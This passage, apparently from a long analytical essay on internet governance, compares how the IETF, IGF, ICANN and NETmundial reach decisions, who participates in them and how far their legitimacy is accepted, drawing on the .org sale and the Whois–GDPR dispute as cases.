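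But the findings also look as if the chairs applied an unstated supermajority. Support of about three quarters was enough for adoption, an even split was not enough for publication, and seven in ten was. The chairs may instead have judged the arguments each time and reached the same view as most participants. Outsiders can't tell, because the chairs published a fraction in July without saying how they chose the people it covered or why they considered each main objection answered. Ivezic thinks the decision was defensible but faults the chairs for not explaining it further, which seems right. Wouters, an IETF official, went through the objections one by one in a single email in November 2025, and the chairs could have done the same without turning the procedure into a vote.

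The chairs had a good reason to select which participants to count. If a campaign can bring in dozens of strangers in a week, counting everyone favors the side that campaigns better. But to discount the strangers, the chairs had to decide who belonged, and they did so after the replies had arrived. A person who distrusts the chairs has no reason to trust that selection. ICANN's GNSO Council avoids this problem because it settles who votes before anyone makes a motion, and a hundred new supporters of one group would not add to its votes. However, somebody must define the groups in advance and keep the boundaries fair.

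Repeated calls also favoured the document's supporters. A failed call sent the draft back for revision, while one successful call moved it on, so opponents had to turn up every time. This was less unfair because the revisions were real, and the third call did put the draft at risk of being dropped. Still, objecting for fifteen months is much harder for unpaid participants than for people whose employers pay them to take part.

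The IETF's method works best when participants share a test for a good answer. Engineers can often settle whether a protocol overloads a network by building it and running it. They could not settle that way how much to trust NIST or the NSA, or how much risk a cautious user should accept from a method nobody has broken. Many questions about how AI systems should behave can't be settled by such tests either, so a chair would have much less evidence for declaring an objection answered.

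## How the IGF gives every group a voice but no decision

The IETF's chairs must eventually decide whether a discussion has produced a result. Nobody has that job at the IGF, because the forum makes no decisions. Officials, company staff, campaigners and engineers can all speak there, but they don't vote.

### What governments settled in Tunis

Each side in the dispute over ICANN gained something at the Tunis summit. The governments that wanted authority over the internet got a promise of "enhanced cooperation", the Tunis Agenda's term for letting governments carry out their roles in international internet policy on an equal footing. ICANN's defenders, including the United States, Europe, companies and civil society groups, kept ICANN in place. Both sides could accept the forum because critics could raise any complaint there and defenders knew it could not issue orders in response.

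The Tunis Agenda also gave each of the other groups its own role. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that Milton Mueller co-founded, argues that this never worked because nobody can keep the roles apart. For example, a rule on who may see a domain holder's name is both a technical specification for registrars and a decision about privacy.

Enhanced cooperation has produced little. A UN working group discussed it from 2016 to 2018 without any substantive result. The forum, the other part of the bargain, took power from nobody and was easier to keep. It began with a fixed term, which governments renewed in 2010 and 2015, as CADE records.

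### Who plans the meeting

A Multistakeholder Advisory Group of about 40 people advises on the programme of the IGF's annual meeting. The UN Secretary-General set it up in 2006 and appoints its members. The IGF's guidance for 2026 allows governments up to 40 percent of the seats and divides the rest equally among civil society, the private sector and the technical community. Governments held nearly half the seats in the first group, according to BTW Media's *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group's Appointment Chain*. They hold about a third in the current one, by the count in the IGF's *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 2026*.

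| Group | First Advisory Group | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 22 | 13 |
| Private sector | 6 | 9 |
| Civil society | 7 | 9 |
| Technical community | 10 | 9 |
| Media | 1 | no separate seat |
| Total | 46 | 40 |

The labels are imprecise. The IGF's *MAG 2026 Members* covers the same 40 people but marks 12 as government and ten as technical community. The difference is probably due to Alan Ramírez García of Peru, who served his first three terms as a government member and now works for LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. The government members include the chief executive of Tuvalu's telecommunications company and a vice president of the organisation that runs China's .cn domain. People would fight over such labels if the Advisory Group voted by House, as ICANN's GNSO Council does, but it doesn't, so a doubtful label changes very little.

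Stakeholder groups can nominate people for the Advisory Group, but no group can insist on its nominee, according to BTW Media. In ICANN's GNSO Council, by contrast, stakeholder groups pick their own members. Advisory Group members serve in a personal capacity, for one-year terms and normally for no more than three in a row. In an older study, *Multi-stakeholder Advisory Group Analysis*, the Indian research organisation CIS complained that the secretariat did not share data on how it handled nominations or why some members returned. The IGF did explain publicly that it kept nine members for a fourth term in 2026 because too many terms were ending at once. Even so, 18 of the 40 members are new, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Group Renewed and MAG Chair Appointed* (2026).

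The Advisory Group decides by rough consensus, and observers can attend most of its meetings, according to the nonprofit law centre ECNL (2025). Former host countries and 16 international bodies, including the ITU and the UN staff pension fund, may also attend and contribute. Governments and the organisations they created therefore have many more participants than their 13 seats suggest.

Kenya, the host of the 2026 IGF, proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence". Advisory Group members thought the wording strayed from the internet and worried about how people might read "governing". They suggested "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", which is now the meeting's title, with "Our Shared Responsibility" added. The group can shape what people talk about, but it has no formal influence beyond that.

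### Sessions, local forums and money

Most of the programme starts with an open call for session proposals. The 2026 call closed on 31 July, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Session Proposals for 2026 IGF*. Applicants may use AI to prepare a proposal, but the Advisory Group agreed not to use AI to evaluate proposals.

Between annual meetings, standing groups called dynamic coalitions each work on a single subject, best practice forums collect experience of what has worked, and policy networks study broad questions in more depth. In 2026 there are four policy networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. People have also set up more than 170 national, regional and youth forums on the IGF's model. In France, for instance, Afnic, the registry for .fr, co-chairs the committee that organises the national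 forum.

All this produces reports and session summaries. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the IGF to send its outcomes to the relevant UN bodies, and asked those bodies to take them into account. But the bodies don't have to give reasons if they ignore an IGF report, whereas ICANN's Board must when it goes against governments' advice.

Funding is a weak point for the forum, which has depended mainly on voluntary contributions. When governments made it permanent, they had not settled how much the UN's own budget would provide. Ermert reported in *Internet Governance*, for the German outlet heise, that Germany's digital minister brought one million euros to the December meeting. The Assembly invited the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable source of funding before its session ended in September 2026.

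### The December 2025 resolution

The decision to make the forum permanent came out of a negotiation about digital policy as a whole that nearly failed, according to Afnic's account. The two diplomats leading the talks put the third revision through a "silence procedure", under which states accept a text if none of them objects within a set time. Some did object, and they reopened several dozen paragraphs. A fourth version met similar objections a few days before the deadline, and the president of the General Assembly had to step in.

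On 17 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/173 without a vote. Ermert reported that the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, distanced itself from parts of the text, as did the United States, Argentina and Israel. The United States had asked for most of the deletions and would have preferred the UN to stay out of digital policy, while Russia wanted to move authority over it to the UN and the ITU. As in ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, states could have serious reservations without breaking the consensus.

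In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments made the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations" with a "continued secretariat" in the UN's economic and social department. The forum no longer has an expiry date, but governments gave it no new power over anyone. They will review the whole summit process again in 2035.

### A dialogue for governments

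The most contested point about the IGF was the role of governments. Some members of the Group of 77, and China, wanted a separate states-only forum, according to the Internet Governance Project. When that idea failed, the debate turned to whether governments should have their own segment within the IGF. Supporters hoped this would get governments talking to each other, and some saw it as the enhanced cooperation promised at Tunis. Opponents feared it would erode the equal standing of the other groups. CADE notes, however, that the IGF already had a track for parliamentarians.

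The wording changed in the last four days of drafting. The UN General Assembly's draft of 13 December called for "a segment" for dialogue among governments, "open to" all stakeholders. In the final resolution, the Assembly asks the forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". The new wording includes other groups in the dialogue itself, where the draft would have let them attend a government event. It also drops "segment", which suggested a separate session.

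It does not determine who may speak or when. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) concluded that it would become clear only in practice whether the dialogue adds anything to the parliamentary track. The Internet Governance Project thought the compromise could work if states used the dialogue to prepare positions and then discussed them with everyone else.

The Advisory Group discussed the question in Nairobi in June 2026, at its first planning meeting under the permanent mandate. The IGF's summary (2026) records strong support for a Government Dialogue "fully embedded within the IGF's multistakeholder model" and a warning against duplicating existing high-level sessions. Participants left the Dialogue's objectives to be defined later.

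When APC (2026), a civil society network, described its plans in early December, the annual meeting had not yet taken place. It was due to run in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December, so there was no record yet of how the Government Dialogue worked.

### Young people as a group

The same resolution recognised young people as a stakeholder group. Dana Cramer, a doctoral student who campaigned for this, describes the effort in CircleID's *Reflecting on WSIS+20 and Youth’s Role in Redefining Stakeholder Classification* (2026). Young participants had been hard to classify because many were also students, interns or fellows of some organisation. During the review, activists from the Asia-Pacific region and a new cross-regional youth caucus lobbied to be included in the text. Cramer believes this was the first stakeholder group in internet governance to emerge through its own campaigning. She suggests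 that Indigenous peoples, judges and medical practitioners could do the same.

Youth gained less recognition than that account implies. Governments named youth in the resolution's introduction and in its passage on follow-up, but in the paragraph on how to govern the internet they listed the longer-established groups and left youth among "all other relevant stakeholders". The 2026 Advisory Group has no youth seats. Saba Tiku, who founded Ethiopia's youth forum and helps lead the Advisory Group's working group on youth, sits as a member of the technical community. When ICANN held a panel in March 2026 on the lessons of the review, it invited no youth representative, and Cramer complained from the audience.

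Adding a group is easy at the IGF because nobody else loses a vote. At ICANN, a sixth Decisional Participant would open every threshold in the Empowered Community to renegotiation, and the existing five would have reason to resist. If the new group represented young people, it would also be unclear whether young engineers counted once or twice. Any scheme for AI rules would face the same difficulty once its groups began to vote, so its designers would need to decide in advance how to admit new groups.

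### Has the UN absorbed the forum?

The Internet Governance Project wanted governments to make the forum permanent by ending the summit process after 20 years and letting the IGF stand on its own beside ICANN and the regional address registries. Instead, it argues, governments moved the discussion inside the UN bureaucracy. It says the resolution repeats the Tunis division of roles and revives the call for enhanced cooperation, without directly recognizing that companies, engineers and civil society already make policy on domain names and internet addresses. The project thinks the change could either make the UN more receptive to other groups or give states a larger role in internet governance.

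The UN was arguably already in charge. The Secretary-General had convened the forum and appointed its advisers since 2006, and the December 2025 resolution continues the existing secretariat. This is a good reason to doubt that the resolution was a takeover, but it also supports much of the underlying complaint, because it means the forum was never independent.

Some advocates of multistakeholder governance welcomed the UN's decision to make the forum permanent. They expected governments to take it more seriously, and large technology companies to come because officials would be there. It is too early to know whether they were right. None of the nine private-sector members of the 2026 Advisory Group works for a large American internet platform, though companies can take part in the forum without a seat. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an expert in international law, told Ermert that the permanent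 mandate was one of the review's major advances.

An independent forum would also have needed money, and a few rich donors can steer an agenda as well as a UN budget committee can. A better test of absorption is whether officials arrive at the Government Dialogue with fixed positions that other groups may only comment on. If they do, Mueller's group will have been right.

### What talk without decisions achieves

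Afnic argues that the IGF matters, even without decision-making power, as a place where groups can reach informal understandings and no single group can claim to be in charge. Participants have less reason to bring in extra supporters or fight over procedure when there is no vote to win. A company can hear an objection without conceding it, and governments that disagree about who should run the internet can attend without endorsing each other's views. The 170 local forums show that the model spreads easily.

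The critics say binding rules are made elsewhere. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) argues that governments now shape the internet through security laws, trade agreements and the UN's convention on cybercrime, while the IGF has become "a space of legitimation and dialogue". Legitimation is the more worrying of the two, because a government or company could point to a panel discussion as proof that it had listened, and then do what it had already planned.

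Both sides accept that the forum cannot bind anyone. They disagree about whether people who talk there go on to make different rules elsewhere, and neither account names a law or contract that changed because of an IGF session. The number of local forums is evidence that people find the format useful, but not that it changes rules. ICANN's plans for Nairobi illustrate the split between discussing and deciding. It announced three sessions, on subjects such as domain names in non-Latin scripts, but CircleID's *ICANN Outlines Internet Governance Agenda for IGF 2026* noted that these were topics for discussion, not commitments. Participants at the June planning meeting wanted more "actionable outcomes", so some of the forum's own supporters find discussion alone insufficient.

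### How NETmundial agreed on a text

In April 2014 the same groups did agree on a text, outside the IGF. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance whose targets included Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, Brazil hosted a two-day meeting in São Paulo called NETmundial. It ended with the *NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement*, which set out principles for governing the internet and listed next steps.

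Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 180 written contributions, a committee drawn from the different groups turned them into a draft, and the public commented on it online. At the meeting, governments, companies, civil society, and the academic and technical communities lined up at separate microphones, and the chairs called on each group in turn so that ministers could not use up the time. Mixed drafting groups then revised the text while other participants watched in silence.

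The organisers asked for rough consensus, not unanimity. Russia, Cuba and India stated objections or reservations at the close, but the statement stood. Under the silence procedure that held up the 2025 resolution, any one of them could have blocked the text.

Participants also postponed questions they could not settle, including net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike, and the exact roles of the different groups. On the roles, they agreed only that people should interpret them flexibly, depending on the issue. Civil society groups were unhappy with the postponement of net neutrality and with the language on surveillance.

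The São Paulo statement was easier to accept because it bound nobody. But the IGF's reports don't bind anyone either, so this cannot fully explain why the São Paulo meeting agreed on a statement. The organisers there also chose people to write a draft and to declare the discussion finished. That gave those people power, which raises a question the IETF also faces about who picks the people who make such judgments.

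A second meeting, NETmundial+10, agreed on guidelines in April 2024 for how groups should work together and reach consensus. The General Assembly "took note" of them in its 2025 resolution, wording that does not commit any government or forum to using them.

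## Who takes part, who dominates and who accepts the results

The organisers of NETmundial, the chairs of IETF working groups and the bodies that nominate ICANN's leaders can choose only from the people who turn up. Anyone can count those people at the IETF, because its drafts, mailing lists and attendance records are public.

### Who writes internet standards

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin and colleagues, 2021) counts RFC authors by employer from 2001 to 2020. Cisco, the network equipment maker, employed the most in every year, and about 12 percent in 2020. Huawei employed 7.1 percent that year and Google 3.8 percent. Ten companies accounted for 35.4 percent of authors, up from 25.6 percent in 2001, and the paper concludes that authorship was becoming more centralised.

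These figures probably overstate the rise in the top ten companies' share of authors, because they appear to cover the same ten companies throughout. Those ten include Google, which had no authors until 2006, and Huawei, whose growth began in 2005. The ten companies that employed the most authors in 2001 would have had a larger share of that year's authors than these ten did.

Later work suggests a flatter trend, with participation staying about as concentrated as before even though the number of individuals fell and fewer organisations wrote drafts. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) followed 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations up to 2023, and counted meetings and emails as well as documents. It identified employers for only 40.8 percent of the people, so the result is rough.

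The regional balance has changed more. The table shows McQuistin's figures for RFC authors beside responses to the IETF's latest survey of its mailing lists, sent out in December 2025.

| Region | RFC authors, 2001 | RFC authors, 2020 | Survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 75% | 44% | 35.9% |
| Europe | 17% | 40% | 40.6% |
| Asia | 6% | 14% | 11.2% |
| Africa | – | about 0.5% | 3.2% |
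| South or Latin America | – | about 0.5% | 3.1% |

Africans and Latin Americans make up a larger share of survey respondents than of the people who write standards. The two figures come from different years and methods, but one reason for the gap may be that subscribing to a mailing list is free, while writing a standard can take years of paid work.

Travel funding also affects who takes part. *Global Standards, Local Voices*, by Silva, Silva and colleagues, compiles the attendance lists of nearly every IETF meeting up to July 2025. About half of all attendees came from the United States and Canada. Attendance from other regions jumped when the IETF met there. More Brazilians travelled to the Buenos Aires meeting than to any other, and Brazilian attendance was highest in the years when two programmes paid people's fares. When a Brazilian body began funding participants again in late 2025,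 it supported 18 of the 25 Brazilians who took part in the next meeting. Most countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have sent fewer than five people in 39 years.

Men made up 80.6 percent of respondents to the 2025 survey and women 9.3 percent, according to the IETF's summary. Among regular participants, the share of women rose from 5.42 percent in 2024 to 9.82 percent. Such a large increase in one year is somewhat doubtful. The IETF (2026) sent the survey to about 50,000 addresses and reports 1,480 respondents in one place and more than 1,700 in another. With so few replies, a small change in who responds can move the figure. The IETF's executive director, Daley (2025), also had to correct the gender, employment and sector charts in the 2023 and 2024 reports.

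A small core of people does much of the IETF's work. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) mapped who replied to whom on the IETF's mailing lists from 2000 to 2019 and ranked participants by how often they linked others. The top tenth sent 43.75 percent of the emails and wrote up to 42 percent of the working drafts. People who reached that group stayed in it for six or seven years on average, and newcomers took longer to reach it than before. The network has become less fragile. In 2000–2004, removing the top 5 percent of participants would have more than halved the largest connected group, but by 2015–2019 it would have taken the top 15 percent.

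### Who takes part in ICANN

*Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022) draws on interviews in 2018 and 2019 with 467 ICANN insiders: the whole Board, 132 staff and 305 people active in its groups. About 32 percent of those who gave their gender were women, about a quarter were 40 or younger, and about a third came from the Global South (low- and middle-income countries). The share of women is more than three times the IETF's, although the ICANN figure includes paid staff.

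These categories overlap. A quarter of the insiders, 120 people, were white men over 40 from richer countries with advanced English. Only five were women of colour aged 40 or under from the Global South with weaker English. Jongen and Scholte also missed anyone who had already given up taking part. One respondent said that people without English skills "don't show up", and another had quit after experiencing sexual intimidation.

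### What a head count leaves out

Two studies link participation in the IETF with influence over its results, although taking part does not guarantee influence. Khare and colleagues found that an author's place in the email network helped predict whether a working group would adopt the author's draft. Zhang and colleagues found that people who change employers become more active for a while, and that their drafts are then more likely to become RFCs, though publication takes longer.

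Experienced engineers may write better drafts, and they know which proposals a group will accept before they spend time on them, so neither result shows that well-connected people push bad drafts through.

Employers' names are also an imperfect guide to influence. Many papers at the Internet Architecture Board's 2021 workshop on IETF data proposed research into industry control, and participants discussed the need to trace indirect affiliations, such as who funds somebody's work, which an email address does not show. A consultant may represent an unlisted client. Counting participants by employer also misses companies that influence a standard by deciding whether to build it into their products.

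IETF participants have some doubt that people in working groups set aside their employers' interests. In the 2025 survey, 63.65 percent of respondents were corporate employees. On a five-point scale, respondents gave an average of 3.39 to the statement that people in working groups contribute as individuals and not as representatives of their employers. This was the lowest score for any statement about working groups for the fourth year running. Respondents gave 4.10 to the statement that groups make decisions by rough consensus, and 3.93 to the statement that groups address all reasonable technical concerns. Many seem to think that employers influence what people argue for but that arguments still get a fair hearing.

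At ICANN, where the Council's seats are fixed, Jongen and Scholte asked insiders who had more influence and scored the answers from 0 (no inequality) to 3 (the most inequality).

| Inequality | Average size perceived | Share choosing the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced English over weaker English | 2.21 | 48.4% |
| Global North over Global South | 2.18 | 40.3% |
| White people over people of colour | 1.36 | between 13% and 16% |
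| Older over younger | 1.28 | between 13% and 16% |
| Men over women | 1.13 | 13.0% |

Women saw a larger gender gap than men (1.41 versus 0.99) and found it more troubling. These are perceptions, but they come from people who have watched the process, and fewer than 2 percent of them thought any of the five advantages was reversed.

The interviewers did not ask who won particular decisions. Testing for capture requires a decision with a public record of what one interest wanted, what others asked for and what ICANN did.

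### The .org case

Many charities and campaign groups use names ending in .org. The Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit set up by the Internet Society, has run .org since 2003, and its income supports the Internet Society, which supports the IETF. Until 2019, the registry's contract with ICANN limited increases in the wholesale price of a name to 10 percent a year.

In March 2019 ICANN's staff proposed to renew the .org contract without its price caps. They wanted .org on the same standard terms as newer domain endings, most of which have no caps. They argued that customers would still be protected by competition between endings, six months' notice of any increase, and the right to renew a name for up to ten years at the old price. ICANN received more than 3,200 comments, and about 98 percent opposed the change. It signed the contract without the caps on 30 June, and the Board held no formal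 vote.

The number of comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people used a form that a trade association for domain investors had circulated. ICANN's ombudsman compared such comments to spam, and the IETF's chairs gave a similar reason for refusing to count heads in the TLS dispute. Still, the form letter did contain a good argument. A charity that has used the same address for twenty years cannot switch cheaply, so competition from other domain endings does little to hold down the price of its existing name.

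On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it would sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry would become a for-profit business and carry $360 million of debt. A former chief executive of ICANN had advised Ethos, and critics suspected that the firm had known ICANN would remove the price caps on .org. The timing is suggestive but does not prove an arrangement, and ICANN also removed the caps on .info and .biz that year. Ethos later offered to limit price rises to an average of 10 percent a year for eight years.

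The contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN began asking for more information in December and postponed its decision several times. In January 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, whose office supervises nonprofits in the state, asked ICANN for documents. On 15 April he urged the Board to reject the sale and warned that his office might act if the Board approved it. The Board rejected the sale on 30 April. It objected to replacing a nonprofit with a company that had to serve its investors, to the debt, and to an untested plan for involving .org users in decisions.

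ICANN's groups had no vote at any stage. A contract renewal is not a GNSO policy, and the Empowered Community has no power to approve or reject renewals or changes in a registry's ownership. Any four of its five members, acting together, could have recalled the Board, but none started the process. The groups could protest, as thousands of people and hundreds of nonprofits outside ICANN did, and the protest probably helped draw Becerra's attention.

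ICANN's Board had been asking hard questions before California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, sent his April letter, so it might have refused the .org sale anyway. But only Becerra could threaten legal consequences if the Board approved the sale, and he did so two weeks before the vote. This suggests that the law outside ICANN did more than the groups inside it, although the law took effect through a consent clause that ICANN had put in its own contract. The refusal protected .org users everywhere, but it was awkward for ICANN, which had left American oversight in 2016, to rely on an official accountable to Californians. Many of the governments that complained at Tunis about dependence on one country would have seen the same dependence here.

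The registrar Namecheap challenged ICANN's decision to remove the price caps through independent review, and in December 2022 a panel found that ICANN had broken its own rules on openness in making that decision. The caps did not return, so Namecheap, like the claimants in the disputes over .africa and .web, won without getting the result it wanted.

The refusal of the sale is evidence that the registry business has not captured ICANN outright, since the buyers lost a $1.135 billion deal. The pricing decision is more worrying because ICANN's staff and one registry negotiated it between themselves, while the people who would pay could only submit comments. An AI company could create the same gap if it let several groups vote on how its models behave but gave them no say over its commercial contracts or changes of ownership.

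### How much confidence people have in these bodies

In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2021) used confidence in ICANN as a proxy for belief in its legitimacy. Between October 2018 and July 2019 they interviewed the 467 insiders and 62 "informed outsiders", people active in internet governance who did not take part in ICANN. They asked, "How much confidence do you have in the current workings of ICANN overall?" Answers ran from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

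Staff averaged 3.11 and board members 3.00, both "high". Community members, the people active in ICANN's groups, averaged 2.45, and outsiders 2.18, a little above "moderate". Every board member agreed to an interview, compared with 41.2 percent of invited community members and 34.4 percent of invited outsiders. If those who declined cared less about ICANN or trusted it less, the real gap is wider.

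Respondents rated other bodies on the same scale. The insiders' averages below give Board, staff and community members weight according to their real numbers.

| Body | ICANN insiders | Informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional address registries | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| IGF | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Respondent's national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| ITU | 1.50 | 1.71 |

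Jongen and Scholte noticed that confidence fell as the role of governments grew. This holds for the insiders, who had chosen to work in a body where governments only advise, but not for the outsiders, who placed the IGF, a United Nations forum, above both ICANN and the address registries. However, the researchers had recruited those outsiders from regular IGF participants, so familiarity may explain part of that result too. The IETF, which reserves no seats for any stakeholder group, ranked first among both insiders and outsiders.

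ICANN's stakeholder groups differed little. Government representatives averaged 2.58, slightly above registries and registrars at 2.45, even though the firms can block a policy and the governments can't. Civil society and other businesses both averaged 2.39. None of the gaps between these groups was statistically reliable. Regional differences were a little larger and ran against expectations. Insiders from Sub-Saharan Africa averaged 2.72 and those from Latin America 2.69, compared with 2.51 for North America and 2.42 for Europe. Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's spending to include underrepresented regions may have worked.

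A separate survey of 860 political and social leaders, not chosen for any link with the internet, fits that explanation. The leaders came from six countries and from international organisations. On a scale from 0 to 3, ICANN averaged 1.70, fifth of fourteen global bodies and just ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Leaders in the United States gave it an average of 1.93, while those in South Africa gave it 1.29 and those in the Philippines 1.27. But 49.7 percent of all respondents had no opinion or didn't answer. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because they judged that too few people had heard of ICANN.

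These figures are old. The interviews ended weeks after ICANN signed the .org contract and before the Internet Society announced the sale. A later article, *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, uses the same interviews with 467 insiders, so it cannot show whether that dispute, or ALAC's two failed petitions, changed their views.

The IETF surveys its participants every year. In December 2025, 57 percent rated the organisation's importance at 9 or 10 out of 10. The survey's "net promoter score" is the share of people who would warmly recommend taking part minus the share who would not. It rose from 26 to 42 in a year among regular participants, but was slightly below zero among new ones. The IETF reported that women gave lower scores than men in its 2024 survey for equal treatment, chances to share their views and feeling part of the community.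 In the 2025 survey, 241 people wrote free comments. Corporate capture was among the main themes, and former leaders raised it more than current ones. Former leaders have less reason to defend the organisation, although some may have left because they were unhappy with it.

### Does turning up give anyone a mandate?

Critics of these bodies argue that confidence among participants is irrelevant. Lu Heng, chief executive of LARUS, a company that deals in internet addresses, distinguishes stakeholders, who are affected by a decision, from principals, who authorise it. In CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* (2026), he argues that gathering stakeholders in a room does not authorise anything. ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) has fifteen members and is supposed to speak for billions of users. ICANN's March 2026 meeting drew 2,195 people, but sessions averaged 47 people in the room.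 He would instead make the people who run networks accountable for binding decisions.

Lu Heng has a stake in this, since his company operates under the address registries' rules. The session numbers are also weaker evidence than he thinks, because ICANN's public sessions don't pass policies. His point about ALAC is harder to answer, and Jongen and Scholte make the related point that At-Large participants are self-selected and have little systematic contact with the wider public.

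One reply is that ICANN and the IETF do not base their authority on who attends their meetings. Nobody has to use an IETF standard, and a registry agrees to follow ICANN's policies when it signs its contract. This argument works well for the IETF but less well for ICANN, because ICANN's contracts also affect people who never signed them, such as those who held .org domain names in 2019.

Another reply is that a real mandate is difficult to obtain. ICANN tried in October 2000, when it let internet users around the world elect five directors online. About 34,000 people voted. ICANN dropped the elections in its reforms two years later. States would formally authorise a treaty body, but many of them are not democracies, and voters in democracies have very little control over what their telecommunications officials agree to at the ITU. Lu Heng's own proposal has the same problem, since most of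 the people who depend on network operators never chose them either.

None of this gives these bodies a mandate, but it does narrow the objection that they lack one. That objection is strongest where a body imposes burdens on people who cannot avoid its rules, and weak where adoption is voluntary.

### Do equal labels hide unequal resources?

Another criticism is that a seat is of little use to a group that lacks time and money. Jongen and Scholte cite several scholars, among them Madeline Carr, who argue that multistakeholder bodies favour powerful interests and marginalise disadvantaged people. In this view, calling everybody a stakeholder makes a volunteer and a company's full-time policy team sound like equals.

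Regular IETF participants spend a median of six hours a week on it, and most have employers who benefit. New participants rated the burden of reading documents as one of the worst parts of taking part. The Brazilian programmes show that money changes who attends.

Defenders can answer that the people these inequalities disadvantage do not reject ICANN. Jongen and Scholte found almost no link between insiders' views of inequality and their confidence in ICANN, even among women, younger people and others in weaker positions. The exception was that insiders who saw an imbalance between rich and poor countries tended to have less confidence. For most participants, whether ICANN was accountable and solved problems mattered more.

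But this evidence shows only what insiders believe, while the critics question whether the imbalance is justified. People who thought the imbalance intolerable may have left before anyone interviewed them. Jongen and Scholte conclude from the same result that insiders who sincerely dislike inequality, but whose confidence doesn't depend on it, are unlikely to insist on reform when it competes with other work.

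Fixed seats are a better answer, since a group keeps its votes even if it has little money. But they leave most of the problem in place, because the noncommercial group casts its six votes on the GNSO Council after the working groups have finished, and a company can pay several people to attend every working group call.

### Compared with what?

Milton Mueller defends these institutions but rejects the word "multistakeholder", which most of their defenders use. In his keynote, published by the Internet Governance Project, he complains that the ideal behind it depends on pretending that conflicts of interest don't exist and that everyone has the time and expertise to join every debate. He wants to protect self-governance by people outside government. His main argument is that 193 governments, each asserting sovereignty over one connected network, would break it up, and that their security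 rules often make everyone else less secure. He points to American regulators who want authority over how internet providers route traffic, and to European rules on companies that run domain names.

Mueller does not claim that the alternative was easy. In 2002 ICANN's own president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it, and Mueller thinks the organisation took thirteen years to settle down. He prefers this approach because the other known options seem worse. These include control by one company, which .com users had with Network Solutions in the 1990s.

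The comparison gives a good reason to keep some body that governments don't control, but not to divide the votes inside it as ICANN does. Someone who shares all of Mueller's fears about states could still want individual users to have seats on the Council, or .org holders to have a say over prices. The .org case also suggests that one need not choose between self-governance and the state, since the sale failed when a self-governing body and a public official each used a power the other lacked. Mueller himself says that the existing internet institutions are in no position to handle matters such as liability for AI applications, and that taking on such matters would probably ruin their present work.

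Other defenders argue that anyone can join the IETF and that the network works. The survey figures partly support this view, since even the informed outsiders gave the IETF 2.80 out of 4, the highest score for any body they rated.

A working network is good evidence that the protocols are sound, but much weaker evidence that the people who depend on them accept how the costs are distributed. Domain names would resolve equally well if .org cost ten times as much, and network effects would keep people using the network even if they thought the rules unfair. The IETF has a stronger claim to acceptance than ICANN because engineers can decline to build a standard they dislike. A charity that dislikes ICANN's terms would have to move to a country-code domain, under another registry's rules, and tell every donor its new address.

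## Deadlock, delay and what ended them

A rule that people dislike and cannot avoid burdens them until someone manages to change it. Several ICANN rules have stayed in place like this for a decade or more, and the IETF has also had stalls. Some of these cases were deadlocks and others were only delays.

### Whois and the European deadline

Whois is the lookup service for domain registrations. Before 2018, ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish the name, postal address, email address and telephone number of anyone who registered a name under a generic ending. Trademark owners, police and security researchers used these records to trace counterfeiters and fraudsters. Privacy advocates, many of them in the GNSO's noncommercial group, objected that people with a family website had to put their home address online.

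In October 2007 the GNSO Council rejected both a plan to publish a contact person's details in place of the owner's and a motion to let the Whois duties lapse. An expert group proposed controlled access in 2014. A GNSO working group began work in 2016 and was still debating the purposes of the data two years later. The records stayed public after each failure, so people who wanted them public were under little pressure to accept a change.

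The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) ended the delay. From 25 May 2018, companies risked large fines for handling Europeans' personal data without a lawful basis, and ICANN's contracts appeared to require them to do this. Eight days before that date, the Board adopted an emergency rule, the Temporary Specification. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2018) set out the power it used. The contracts let two thirds of the Board, or eleven of sixteen directors, impose a temporary rule without a GNSO vote if the rule is necessary for stability or security and as narrow as feasible. The Board must renew the rule every 90 days, can keep it for at most a year, and must start the normal policy process at once.

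Registrars still had to collect everything, but a member of the public who looked up a name would now see little more than technical data and a way to message its owner. The Board thought parts of the rule might contradict governments' advice from March. The GAC asked for time to clarify that advice, and the Board put off any formal finding of conflict. The emergency procedure therefore bypassed the Council's vote and postponed the negotiation that governments could otherwise have expected.

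What the law required remained in dispute. ICANN sued EPAG, a German registrar owned by the Canadian company Tucows, for refusing to collect all the contact details. In its account, reproduced by Domain Mondo (2018), Tucows argued that ICANN had started with the old system and removed as little as possible, while Tucows had started with the law and rebuilt from there. ICANN lost four times in the German courts, according to the trade blog Domain Brothers, but continued to require other registrars to collect the data.

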